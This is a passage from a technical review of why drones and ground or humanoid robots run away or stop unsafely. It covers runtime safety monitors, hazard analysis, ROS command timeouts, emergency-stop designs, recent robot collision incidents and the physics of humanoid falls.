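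Wind blowing towards the fence reduces the drone's effective braking. If it reduces deceleration by 1 m/s², the distance needed to stop grows from 35.6 to 45 metres. If the wind is faster than the drone's top airspeed, no distance is enough. The model behind the F-16 tests leaves out wind, which matters much less to a fast jet than to a small quadcopter. A monitor for small drones should estimate the wind and the available braking during the flight and switch earlier when conditions are poor.

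Van Beers and colleagues also object that most barrier functions on quadcopters limit position or tilt but not how fast the drone rotates or its motors spin, so a drone can start to tumble while well within those limits. Their early-warning method is meant for some of these cases.

#### Monitors around learned controllers

The F-16 flights are strong evidence that the monitor works, because a pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits is a demanding test. They are weaker evidence that it would work with learned controllers, which can change their commands much faster than a person can.

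An override can also interfere with what a learned controller does well. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two monitors for a learned model that keeps small drones apart when satellite positioning is poor. One monitor overrode the model's commands whenever the next step looked unsafe, with no measurable improvement. The other didn't change the commands but gave the model the most dangerous positions within the range of possible error, and near collisions fell by 90%.

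According to the study, the model had learnt to resolve conflicts over several steps, and an override that considers only one step disrupts this. Correcting the input lets the model act as it was trained to, but protects only against bad position data. If the model itself has a dangerous flaw, only a monitor that can change its commands will help.

A controller that adapts in flight can also work against a safety override. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a filter that makes the smallest change needed to keep a fixed-wing drone's roll and pitch within limits. The controller would treat such a change as an error to correct, and might counter it more strongly each time. The design therefore excludes the filter's changes from the error the controller learns from.

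### Finding the failure before take-off

Most accidents in the official reports had a cause that somebody could have found on the ground. Hazard analysis, simulation, formal proof and checklists each find different kinds of causes.

#### Hazard analysis

The older methods mostly start with parts that break. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work out what would happen if each component failed. Applied to the Airspeeder, this analysis should have shown that a dead battery in the kill switch would leave the motors running.

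System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with commands instead, because a command can be dangerous even when every part works. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, set out its four steps. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, work out when each command would be unsafe, and look for the reasons it might happen. The command to stop a drone's motors shows how the third step works:

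| How the command can be unsafe | Known case |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The Airspeeder's kill switch had no effect |
| It comes when it should not | The Orca and two MK30s shut down in the air |
| It comes too late | The Durham drone had already climbed to 196 metres |
| It ends too soon | A PX4 drone's motors restart if the operator releases the kill switch within five seconds |

Such a table is easy to fill in after the accidents. Beforehand, the analysts would have had a much longer list and no crashes to show them which lines mattered. For example, Elizebeth and colleagues studied electric passenger aircraft flying between a London heliport and Silverstone, and found 317 unsafe commands. They analysed 110 of these in full and derived 432 safety requirements. After ranking them and removing duplicates, they had 124 high-priority requirements, 56 of which existing aviation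 rules and procedures did not cover.

STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is, so the team had to add its own ranking method. Several studies the team reviewed found that STPA identified every cause the older methods did, plus others. Another found that STPA was better at revealing software errors, while failure mode analysis was better at revealing broken components, which is a good reason to use both.

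#### Simulation that searches for failures

A simulator can test a drone in conditions too dangerous to try outdoors. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one built around the causes found in accident reports, including 50 from the AAIB. The user loads the drone's real software and sets a requirement, such as finishing a route in gusts of 23 mph (37 km/h) without hitting anything. The program then varies the conditions, monitors each flight and reports every violation. Users can also connect their own hand controllers, so a test can include the operator's mistakes.

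This approach could have revealed that the Airspeeder would climb after losing its radio link. A single test that cut the radio during a banked turn would have been enough. It could also have shown the Docklands operator how the swarm would behave in twice the permitted wind.

A simulator cannot reveal a fault that its model leaves out. The simulated Poole drone would have flown home unless somebody had programmed in the real drone's undocumented tilt limit. The platform's models of satellite, radio and sensor faults, which account for many of the known flyaways, were still incomplete when the team described it.

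#### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every flight that a mathematical model allows, whereas a simulation tests only some of them. For the fence rule, engineers would prove that if the spare distance h starts above zero, no permitted command can make it negative. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for a drone that loses a rotor. In its simulation, the drone keeps following its path after the failure.

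Formal proof is well suited to catching coding mistakes such as the missing speed cap in PX4. It might also have caught the filter that defeated the Orca's protection against a wrong switch position, if the model had included signal timing. A proof would have missed the flaw that made Amazon's MK30 drones fall if it assumed that the lidar was accurate. If engineers had allowed for an error in any one sensor, the proof would have failed and revealed that a single false reading could stop the motors in flight.

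The F-16's small g-force violations show that a proof applies only to the model of the vehicle. A proof also does not cover human errors such as forgetting to lock a motor arm.

#### Checklists

Checklists are best at catching mistakes in preparation. They could have caught the loose collar at West Bridgford, the battery that was probably not fully inserted at Poole, the missing home point at Henley, the unsent file in Orlando and the "disarm" switch at Coventry. They would not have revealed Amazon's software fault or the tilt limit that DJI left out of its manual.

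A second check helps only if it is independent. If one person overlooks a loose collar once in 50 checks, two people working separately would both miss it once in 2,500. If the second person just glances at an arm that the first has declared locked, the two would still miss a loose collar close to once in 50 checks. Each person should therefore twist the collar instead of judging by how firm the arm feels.

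## Do wheeled robots run away too?

A wheeled robot can run away, but usually for a different reason than a drone. A drone drifts off when it loses something it needs to hold its position. A wheeled robot on level ground needs nothing to stay where it is, so it normally runs away only if a motor keeps turning when it should have stopped. Few such cases are on record. In most of the recent injuries reported in the news, software was still steering the robot but misread a signal or did not give way. Injury statistics rarely separate runaways from these errors, so runaways may be more common than they appear.

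### What changes when the machine can stand still

| Cause | Drone in the air | Wheeled robot on level ground |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Has to fly home or land by itself | Can stop and wait |
| Wrong position or heading | May fly off even when it should be hovering | May drive to the wrong place, but can still stop |
| Loss of power | Falls | Rolls to a halt |
| Wind | Can overpower the motors | Rarely moves a robot with its brakes on |
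| Software error | Can stop the motors or send the drone away | Can start the motors or keep them running |
| Operator error | Can leave an arm unlocked or a file unsent | Can leave a gate open or enter the wrong wheel size |

Wheeled robots differ most from drones in how they respond to a lost link. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes remotely controlled military robots that weigh 50 to 100 lb (23 to 45 kg) and travel at up to about 6 mph (10 km/h). Concrete, stone and steel weaken their radio signals so much that in a city the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards. If such a robot stops when it loses contact in a tunnel, it will stay there, though somebody may have to fetch it.

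Position errors are also easier to handle on the ground. A satellite-guided lawnmower with a 10-metre position error could leave the lawn with its blades turning, but if the software detects the error, it only has to stop the wheels and blades.

Wind has little effect on a wheeled robot while its wheels are locked. A 72 km/h wind pushes with about 70 newtons on a 35 kg delivery robot with 0.3 m² facing the wind, while locked tyres on dry pavement can resist roughly 200 newtons. If the wheels turn freely, a 22 km/h breeze can supply the 7 newtons or so needed to roll the robot.

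Operator mistakes can also let a robot escape. *Russian 'runaway robot' causes traffic jam* (Perlongo, 2016) relays a report that a robot got out because a laboratory engineer forgot to shut a gate, so the machine may have been driving normally.

### A motor that keeps following the last command

Many small robots have a driven wheel on each side and steer by turning the two at different speeds. This arrangement is known as differential drive. ROS, a widely used open-source collection of robot software, includes a controller for it. A navigation program or joystick sends the controller a forward speed v and a turning rate ω, and the controller calculates how fast each wheel should turn:

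left wheel = (v − ωW/2) / r

right wheel = (v + ωW/2) / r

where W is the distance between the wheels and r is their radius. The motor drivers, the circuits that power the motors, then hold each wheel at its speed. If a wheel slows on a hill, its driver adds power.

A wheeled robot can run away if its navigation program crashes while it is moving. Unless something cancels the last command, the motor drivers keep the wheels turning until a new command arrives, the battery runs out or the robot hits something it cannot push aside. This is the ground equivalent of a flyaway, similar to the frozen throttle that made the Airspeeder climb at Goodwood.

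The usual protection is a timeout. According to the documentation for the current development version of ROS's *diff_drive_controller*, the controller treats a command as stale after 0.5 seconds by default and stops the robot. According to a ROS change log, the software replaces a command that is too old with a speed of zero.

The robot still travels some distance after its last command, just as a drone does when it brakes for a geofence. At 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, it covers 0.75 metres during the timeout. If it then brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs another 0.75 metres, so it stops after 1.5 metres. Without a timeout it would cover 90 metres in a minute. The same timeout and braking rate give these distances at other speeds:

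| Robot | Speed | Distance with a timeout | Distance in a minute without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow security robot | 1.6 km/h | 0.3 m | 27 m |
| Robot in the example | 5.4 km/h | 1.5 m | 90 m |
| Fast delivery robot | 8 km/h | 2.8 m | 133 m |
| Small military robot | 9.7 km/h | 3.7 m | 161 m |

ROS sets no limit on deceleration by default, but the owner of a tall robot may need one, because hard braking can tip it forwards. Tipping begins when the deceleration exceeds

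g × d / H

where d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and H is the height of the centre of mass. With d at 20 cm and H at 60 cm, the limit is about 3.3 m/s². Gentler braking keeps the robot upright but lengthens the stop.

A timeout in this controller does not cover every fault. It runs on the robot's own computer and stops working if that computer freezes, so the motor drivers need their own timeout. It also reacts only to missing or old commands, so the robot will keep moving if a faulty program keeps sending the same speed with a fresh time stamp. Some cheap drone receivers similarly hide a lost link by repeating the last stick position.

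A timeout does not help with a wrong setting either. If somebody enters half the true wheel radius, the controller turns the wheels too fast, and the robot drives at double the requested speed.

### Slopes, slipping wheels and stuck drives

Some of the clearest accounts of uncommanded movement concern SWORDS, a remotely controlled armed robot on tracks that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. In *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), a spokeswoman for its maker, Foster-Miller, lists three cases, all before the robot's 2006 safety certification. One came from a loose wire and another from a broken solder joint. The company responded by duplicating the wiring on every circuit and double-soldering the connections.

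In the remaining case, testers left the robot running on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours. The motor began to overheat, so the robot shut it off and slid back down. Gizmodo describes the motor as burnt out, but in both accounts the robot moved because it lost the motor power holding it in place.

These faults may have had nothing to do with the end of the Iraq trial. Shay writes that the Army stopped it before the robots had fired a shot and never said publicly exactly what had happened.

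The hill test shows why cutting the power is not always enough to stop a robot. A 35 kg delivery robot with no brakes and freely turning wheels would reach about 18 km/h, roughly three times its normal speed, after rolling 20 metres down a 5-degree slope. Brakes that clamp when the power fails prevent this. *What to Do in an Emergency*, from the manual for the LD-250 warehouse robot, tells staff to hold down a brake button while they push the robot by hand, for example when its battery is too low to drive it.

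Slipping wheels cause a subtler problem. The ROS controller estimates the robot's movement from the rotation of its wheels, so it counts a wheel spinning on wet leaves as forward motion. The resulting change in the estimated heading is

heading change = (right wheel distance − left wheel distance) / W

If a robot's wheels are 50 cm apart and one spins an extra 5 cm, the heading error is about 6 degrees. Uncorrected, that puts the robot 2 metres off its line after another 20 metres, which could be in the road. Cameras or other sensors can correct the heading. ROS has an optional setting that estimates movement from the commanded speeds alone, so even a jammed wheel doesn't affect the estimate.

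A motor driver can also fail in a way that keeps its motor running. If this happens on one side only, the robot may not get far. With one wheel stuck at 1.5 m/s and the other stopped 50 cm away, the robot circles the stopped wheel about once every two seconds. If both sides fail this way, it goes straight. Neither a timeout nor a stop command will help if the driver no longer responds, so something else has to disconnect the motors.

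### Emergency stops that work by radio

DARPA, the US military's research agency, faced this risk when it organised its first Grand Challenge, a 2004 desert race for full-size driverless vehicles. It later revised the rules so that teams no longer needed to develop an emergency stop, because the agency would provide and operate one for all of them.

One entrant's vehicle was wired so that such a stop could cope with its own faults. According to Overbot, the team's site, the computer could control the throttle only while an electromagnet had power. That required both the radio stop's relay and a second relay, switched by the computer, to be closed. A broken wire in that chain should therefore have ended the computer's control of the throttle. The AAIB would have preferred this arrangement for the Airspeeder's kill switch, and it suits a ground vehicle better, since an unnecessary stop does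 not make it fall.

DARPA made a different choice for a later contest in tunnels and caves. Its *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) required a 9-gram radio receiver on every mobile robot heavier than 0.5 kg. The receiver's output voltage is low in normal operation. When a stop signal arrives, it goes high and stays there until somebody resets it, so a brief signal is enough. But if the receiver loses power, its output will probably be low, just as in normal operation. This is the kind of latent failure that the AAIB criticised in the Airspeeder.

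A robot had 30 seconds to halt after the signal, long enough to travel 45 metres at 1.5 m/s and far too slow to protect someone in its path. The agency wanted this stop mainly so that staff could safely collect the robots after a run. Teams also had to fit their own radio stop and emergency stops on the robot.

IGVC, a student contest for ground vehicles, requires them to be able to stop quickly. The radio stop must work from at least 100 feet (30 metres) away and must use hardware instead of software, so a frozen program cannot block it. A robot running away at 1.5 m/s would cover that distance in 20 seconds, so the person holding the switch has to react fairly quickly. The 2026 rules of ELROB (2025), a European robot trial, also have a section on wireless emergency stops.

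Farm machines use similar devices. Sabanto's *Error*, a support page from a maker of autonomy kits for farm equipment, describes a red stop button on the vehicle and a handheld remote kill switch. Burro's *Emergency Procedure* describes an override mode for moving a farm robot that has stopped against an obstacle. The mode disables the bumper and the Stop button for 30 seconds, and each press of the forward or reverse button moves the robot at most 1 metre. A stuck button should therefore do little harm, although the 1-metre limit, as Burro describes it, does not cover the on-screen manual control.

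### Runaway motion or a missed person?

A robot can hit someone without having run away. Its motors may be following every command while its software fails to detect a person or misjudges who should go first. The remedy is better detection, and a command timeout would not help.

#### Tempe: a robot that reversed

On 22 September 2023, a Starship delivery robot knocked down a parking employee at Arizona State University in Tempe. *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), the campus police report, draws on footage from two security cameras. The employee waited for the robot to pass and then walked behind it. The robot suddenly reversed and knocked her onto her back. It moved forward several feet, reversed towards her again while she lay there, and stopped before it reached her. She had lower back pain and a cut about 4 inches (10 cm) long on her arm.

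This incident is closer to a runaway than the other recent cases, but it may not have been one. Shortly before, the same robot had stopped and backed up as a car tried to enter the garage, so reversing may have been its programmed way of avoiding traffic. Van Buhler saw no car entering and nothing in front of the robot when it hit the employee. The footage is consistent with either a false obstacle reading or a faulty command. The robot stopped short of her the second time, which suggests that the brakes or motors still responded. The employee later sued the company, according to *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026).

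#### Palo Alto: two accounts of a toddler's fall

On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The K5 is 5 feet tall and weighs 300 lb (136 kg). Crowe (2016), in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall [Updated]*, reports conflicting accounts. The boy's mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving. Knightscope said the robot veered left to avoid him, he ran backwards into it, and it stopped.

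The boy's right foot swelled but was not broken, according to Fortune (2016). His mother said the robot had run over it. Knightscope said the robot had registered no vibration and its motors had not faulted, as they would have if they had met an obstacle. This is weak evidence that the robot missed his foot, because a toddler's foot might offer too little resistance for such a heavy machine to detect.

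The mother said a guard had told her that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier, while Knightscope said its machines had covered more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. If the mother's account of the collision is right, the robot failed to detect a small child at close range. Neither her account nor Knightscope's describes a robot that had stopped following its software.

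#### Collisions in 2025 and 2026

On 22 October 2025, a cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey, went over his handlebars after colliding with a delivery robot made by Avride. He reported a concussion and a broken collarbone and claimed that the robot had suddenly cut in front of him, according to 이 (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (*배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*). News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) says the robot drove into him.

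Bystanders reportedly blocked the robot with their legs when it set off to finish its delivery. The robot was probably following its route rather than running away, but setting off again is still a serious design fault, because a robot should stay put after hitting somebody. The crash is also hard to reconcile with Avride's claim on its website that the robot stops immediately for unexpected objects and never collides with people.

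On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to the city's transport company in ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The bus then hit the robot and pushed it along the road.

Starship, which developed the robot, blamed a combination of factors. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that it was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. The robot's light sensor had also malfunctioned. The company thought the lack of approaching vehicles might have contributed to the robot's crossing.

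The transport company accused the robot of leaving the scene. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, replied that the robot had contacted the support team, whose job was to move it off the road, and had then waited at the kerb. It stayed for about ten minutes. Aaviksoo also said that staff do not watch the robots constantly because the company has several thousand. A support team is useful after a collision, but it could not have prevented this one.

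A Serve Robotics delivery robot hit the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란*. Nobody was hurt, and the company said it was reviewing the accident. Many sensors have trouble detecting glass, so the crash does not show that the steering or brakes failed. Breaking traffic rules seems to be the more familiar complaint. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, says delivery robots too often fail to understand the rules of the road or the pavement.

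### What the injury records can and cannot count

The official figures come mostly from workplaces, where industrial robot arms dominate. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Sener and Chen identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly leg and foot fractures. That is about three accidents a year, but the reports cover only workers, so they would not include injuries to members of the public, such as a child in a shopping centre or a passing cyclist.

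Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* describes an analysis by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) that found 41 robot-related worker deaths between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them, so other robots accounted for about seven deaths in 26 years. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, 75.7% of the claims involved robotic arms.

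None of these totals shows how many mobile robots were out of control. A vehicle that doesn't respond to a stop command can cause the same fracture as one that fails to detect a worker's foot. NIOSH has said that there are no standard codes for robot injuries, according to Claims Journal (2019). The article also reports safety advice from Washington state after accidents, one of them fatal, involving a laser-guided forklift and a demolition robot. Investigators in that state look for robot cases by searching injury records for keywords, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. They could easily miss a claim that described the machine as a cart or a truck.

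Records are even sparser for public streets. After the Tallinn crash, an Estonian road safety official told ERR News that the national database contained no accidents in which a delivery robot had caused casualties, but that some might not have been reported to the police.

Companies publish how much their robots drive. Starship's robots had made 11 million deliveries and covered 24 million km in seven countries, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). These figures do not give an accident rate without a count of injuries and runaways over the same distance.

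Aaviksoo also said that the robots had crossed the Tallinn junction successfully more than 4,000 times. For one failure in about 4,000 crossings, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from one in 160,000 to one in 700. Even that range may mislead, because the company gave the figure for this junction only after a crash there.

### How hard a robot hits

A delivery robot usually hits with much less energy than a falling drone.

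| Vehicle | Energy |
|---|---|
| 136 kg security robot at 1.6 km/h | 14 J |
| 35 kg delivery robot at 6 km/h | 49 J |
| 45 kg military robot at 9.7 km/h | 160 J |
| 60 kg delivery robot at 11 km/h | 280 J |
| 35 kg robot after rolling freely 20 m down a 5-degree slope | 460 J |
| 1 kg drone after a 50 m fall, ignoring air resistance | 490 J |

Air resistance might reduce the drone's energy to about 190 joules, still nearly four times that of the 35 kg delivery robot at its normal speed. But a larger, faster robot can have more energy than the drone. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, cites crash tests that found a 60 kg robot moving at 11 km/h could severely injure people. The danger was greatest for children, because such a robot can strike them directly in the head or torso.

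A robot on a pavement is also near people for most of its journey, whereas a drone spends much of its flight high above them. The robot can cause an injury even when the energy comes from something else. An 80 kg cyclist riding at 20 km/h has about 1,200 joules of kinetic energy, far more than the robot in the way, and the passengers in Tallinn fell because their bus braked.

Kinetic energy also doesn't measure how hard a robot keeps pushing after contact. A speed controller adds power when something blocks the wheels, so a 35 kg robot that pins a person against a wall can keep pushing with up to about 200 newtons before its tyres slip. If a 136 kg robot rolls over a foot with a quarter of its weight on one wheel, that wheel presses down with about 330 newtons, however slowly the robot is moving.

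## Is stopping always safe for a robot on the ground?

Stopping is usually the safest thing a wheeled robot can do, but not on a railway crossing. Two-legged robots need power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes them fall.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, defines the categories, and the company's support pages list when its arms use each one.

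| Category | What happens | When a robot arm uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the brakes stop each joint | After a fault, or when the arm exceeds a safety limit |
| 1 | The arm stops under control, then the power goes off | When someone presses the emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm stops under control and the power stays on | For a protective stop, such as when someone enters a guarded area |

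A Category 0 stop does not need working control software, so it is the right choice after a fault. But the arm may leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. A Category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but needs a working controller until the arm stops. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* lists assembly lines and computer-controlled cutting machines as typical uses of Category 1.

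All three usually work for an empty wheeled robot on level ground, but loads and slopes make the choice harder. A raised load can drop when the power goes off, so *Stop Categories*, an article for machine builders, advises adding a mechanical brake. A 20 kg box that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 290 joules of energy.

Braking too hard can also throw a load off. A box on a flat deck starts to slide when the robot's deceleration exceeds

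μg cos θ − g sin θ

where μ is the coefficient of friction between box and deck, and θ is the downhill slope. With μ at 0.3, the limit is 2.9 m/s² on the level and 2.1 m/s² on a 5-degree ramp. A robot that always brakes at 2.5 m/s² would keep its load on the flat and lose it on the ramp.

### Robots that stop in the wrong place

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot stopped on a railway line in Miami, and a passenger train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. According to FOX Business' *SEE IT*, a witness said that the robot had been there for about 15 minutes and that a delivery driver had told the company where it was. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time.

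If the witness is right about the 15 minutes, monitoring was not enough. A remote pilot cannot drive a robot whose hardware has failed, but can call the railway. The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* says a train may need more than 1 km to stop. At 100 km/h, a train covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, so a warning several minutes ahead would probably have been early enough. Coco's published statements do not mention any warning to the railway.

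A robot that stops whenever it loses its radio link could get stuck on a railway crossing with nothing else wrong. A better rule would be for the robot to check its link, battery and motors before entering, then finish crossing even if the link drops, unless something is in the way. At 1.5 m/s, 4 metres of track takes less than three seconds. If a motor failed halfway across, somebody would have to push the robot clear. Brakes that clamp when the power fails are valuable on a hill, but they would make the robot harder to push unless bystanders could release them. Bystanders would also need to be able to release the brakes if a robot stalled across an ambulance entrance.

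Driverless cars have also stopped on tracks. NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* describes a passenger jumping out of a Waymo car on a light-rail line in Phoenix that same month. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, another Waymo car stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego in November 2026 and reversed through a lowered barrier to get clear. Breaking the barrier was much better than staying on the tracks.

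### Why a humanoid falls when the power goes

A standing humanoid constantly corrects its balance with its motors. If they lose power, its knees buckle and it topples. Even if its joints locked, a small lean would grow quickly. For a stiff body whose centre of mass is at height h, the lean after t seconds is roughly

lean = starting lean × cosh(t√(g/h))

With h at 0.7 metres, a 3-degree lean becomes about 30 degrees in 0.8 seconds.

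A four-legged robot that walks slowly can keep three feet on the ground and its centre of mass above the triangle between them, so it does not need quick corrections to stay upright. At a trot it often has only two feet down and must balance actively. Its motors hold up its body in either case, so cutting the power makes its legs fold. A 15 kg robot dog whose body drops 25 cm on flat ground releases about 37 joules, but on stairs it could tumble much further.

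Conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine becomes safe when the power goes off. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) use the term "fail-passive gap" for the failure of this assumption in humanoids, which need power to stay balanced. They compared a humanoid with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, in which two switches cut the power. By calculation, that whole reference system fails dangerously once in about 136 million hours. In the humanoid, balancing software replaces the two switches, and nobody has established how often that software fails.

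They also built a 3 by 1.5 metre test cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes. If someone crosses a light beam on the open side, a safety computer sends a stop command by radio and the robot halts on its feet. The robot should also halt if the radio fails. The researchers cut the connection 12 times, in four ways, and each time the robot was standing stably within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but after only 12 trials the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

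#### How far away people must stay

The stopping time determines how far the light beam must be from the robot. The standard formula is

distance = K × T + C

where K is a person's assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, T is the total stopping time and C is a small allowance for a hand reaching between the beams. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, which gives 1.8 metres before the allowance. If the radio has failed, the robot may wait up to 0.19 seconds before it reacts. The time is then nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2 metres. A robot walking towards the person at 0.5 m/s could add another 0.6 metres, for a total close to the full length of the cell. Faster electronics would hardly help, because the robot's own movement takes up to a second of this time.

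#### A stop that does not fit the categories

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the standing halt to a Category 1 stop. Category 2 seems a closer match, because the power stays on after the robot stops. But according to *Stop Categories*, the standards do not allow a Category 2 stop for emergencies.

Sitting or kneeling would solve this. The robot would lower itself into a pose it can hold without power and then switch off, which is a true Category 1 stop. This takes time, and if the robot remains dangerous while it lowers itself, each extra second adds 1.6 metres to the distance people must keep.

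### When a humanoid should not try to stop

A walking humanoid cannot simply freeze, especially with one foot in the air. To stop in one step, it has to put its foot far enough ahead to catch its moving body:

step length = v√(h/g)

To stop in a single step, a robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground must step about 27 cm if it is moving at 1 m/s, 53 cm at 2 m/s and 80 cm at 3 m/s. An 80 cm step would be difficult for a robot about 1.3 metres tall, though it could take several steps to stop.

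Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, found a limit in the same range. They trained a stopping program in simulation and tested it from 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. The simulated G1 stopped on its feet from 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined gradually at higher speeds. The researchers put the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states at around 2 to 3 m/s.

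The system also decides whether to attempt the stop, using two neural networks. One estimates the chance of success, and the other estimates how close the robot is to falling. Unless both estimates have been favourable for five readings in a row, the robot goes into a damping mode, in which its joints resist movement while it collapses.

The decision rule prevents most attempts to stay upright that would fail, but it causes many unnecessary falls. In 16,161 simulated stops, always trying to stay upright led to 797 falls. The rule allowed only 31 of those failed attempts, but it also rejected 1,491 that would have worked. If every rejected attempt ends in a collapse, the total rises to 2,288 falls, nearly three times as many. This is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much less harmful than a failed stop, but Long and colleagues did not test that.

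They also tried the stopping program on a real G1, triggering it near the riskiest moment of each movement. The program failed in 5 of 90 attempts during the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 during the hardest. They inferred the falls from the networks' readings because they had not recorded the robot's pose.

#### When the stop itself causes a collision

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an emergency stop can be unsafe even if the robot stays upright. A G1 humanoid picked up an object from a conveyor, carried it away and put it down. Its emergency stop made it stand with both arms raised beside its body. Most unsafe stops in simulation happened because the upper body hit something while moving into that pose, so stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, rather than walking.

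The monitor predicts whether a stop would succeed and can stop the robot before it reaches a position where stopping would fail. In simulation, the monitor at its strictest setting recognised more than 99% of unsafe positions but also flagged about 38% of safe ones. In data from the real robot, it recognised 94% of unsafe positions and wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones.

Sun and colleagues claim too much when they argue that accuracy above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, an industrial safety level. The figure comes from simulation, and a safety level also requires evidence about hardware and software faults. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, are more cautious and say that this kind of monitor does not provide a certifiable argument by itself.

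### How hard a humanoid falls

The energy of a fall depends on how far the robot's centre of mass drops. If it starts at half the robot's height H and ends about 10 cm above the floor, the energy is

E = mg(H/2 − 0.1)

When a humanoid robot topples, the top of its head can hit the ground faster than an object dropped from the same height, because the rest of the body helps swing it down. For a stiff, uniform body of height H that pivots at the feet, the top of the head hits the ground at √(3gH).

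| Robot | Energy of the fall | Speed of the head |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kg, 1.2 m tall | 150 J | 21 km/h |
| 42 kg, 1.4 m tall | 250 J | 23 km/h |
| 80 kg, 1.8 m tall | 630 J | 26 km/h |

Only part of this energy would reach a person, and the harm also depends on how quickly it is transferred and over how large an area. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, notes that energy is a better guide to injury than to pain. Even so, the largest robot in the table carries nearly eight times the 80 joules that European rules allow a light drone to transfer to a person's head.

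If the 42 kg robot first knelt and lowered its centre of mass to 40 cm, a fall would release about 120 joules, roughly half as much as a fall from standing height.

Padding spreads the force of an impact over a larger area and a longer time, although it does not reduce the energy. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. The covered robot survived more than thirty hard falls, including falls after a power cut, while the uncovered robot broke after one or two. The material also reduced the peak pressure when the robot's arm hit a punching bag from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals (MPa).

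That is a large improvement, but a padded robot could still hurt someone, because the international limits for robots working beside people are roughly 1 to 3 MPa for steady pressure and about twice that for a brief knock on most parts of the body. Several of the researchers work for the robot's maker, which has an interest in the result.

A robot can also learn to fall with less damage to itself. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detects an unavoidable fall and takes over, cutting the peak contact force by 68%. To protect expensive parts, its training penalises blows to the robot's head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as blows to its shins and shoulders. The training includes no penalty for landing on a bystander.

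Limiting joint torque would reduce how hard a robot can push. A hip limited to 100 newton-metres can push with about 140 newtons at the end of a 70 cm leg. But a 4 kg leg already swinging at 5 m/s carries 50 joules of kinetic energy, which a torque limit does not remove. If the limit is too low, the robot may also be too weak to catch itself when it stumbles, so this safeguard suits arms better than legs.

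### Humanoids that misbehaved on film

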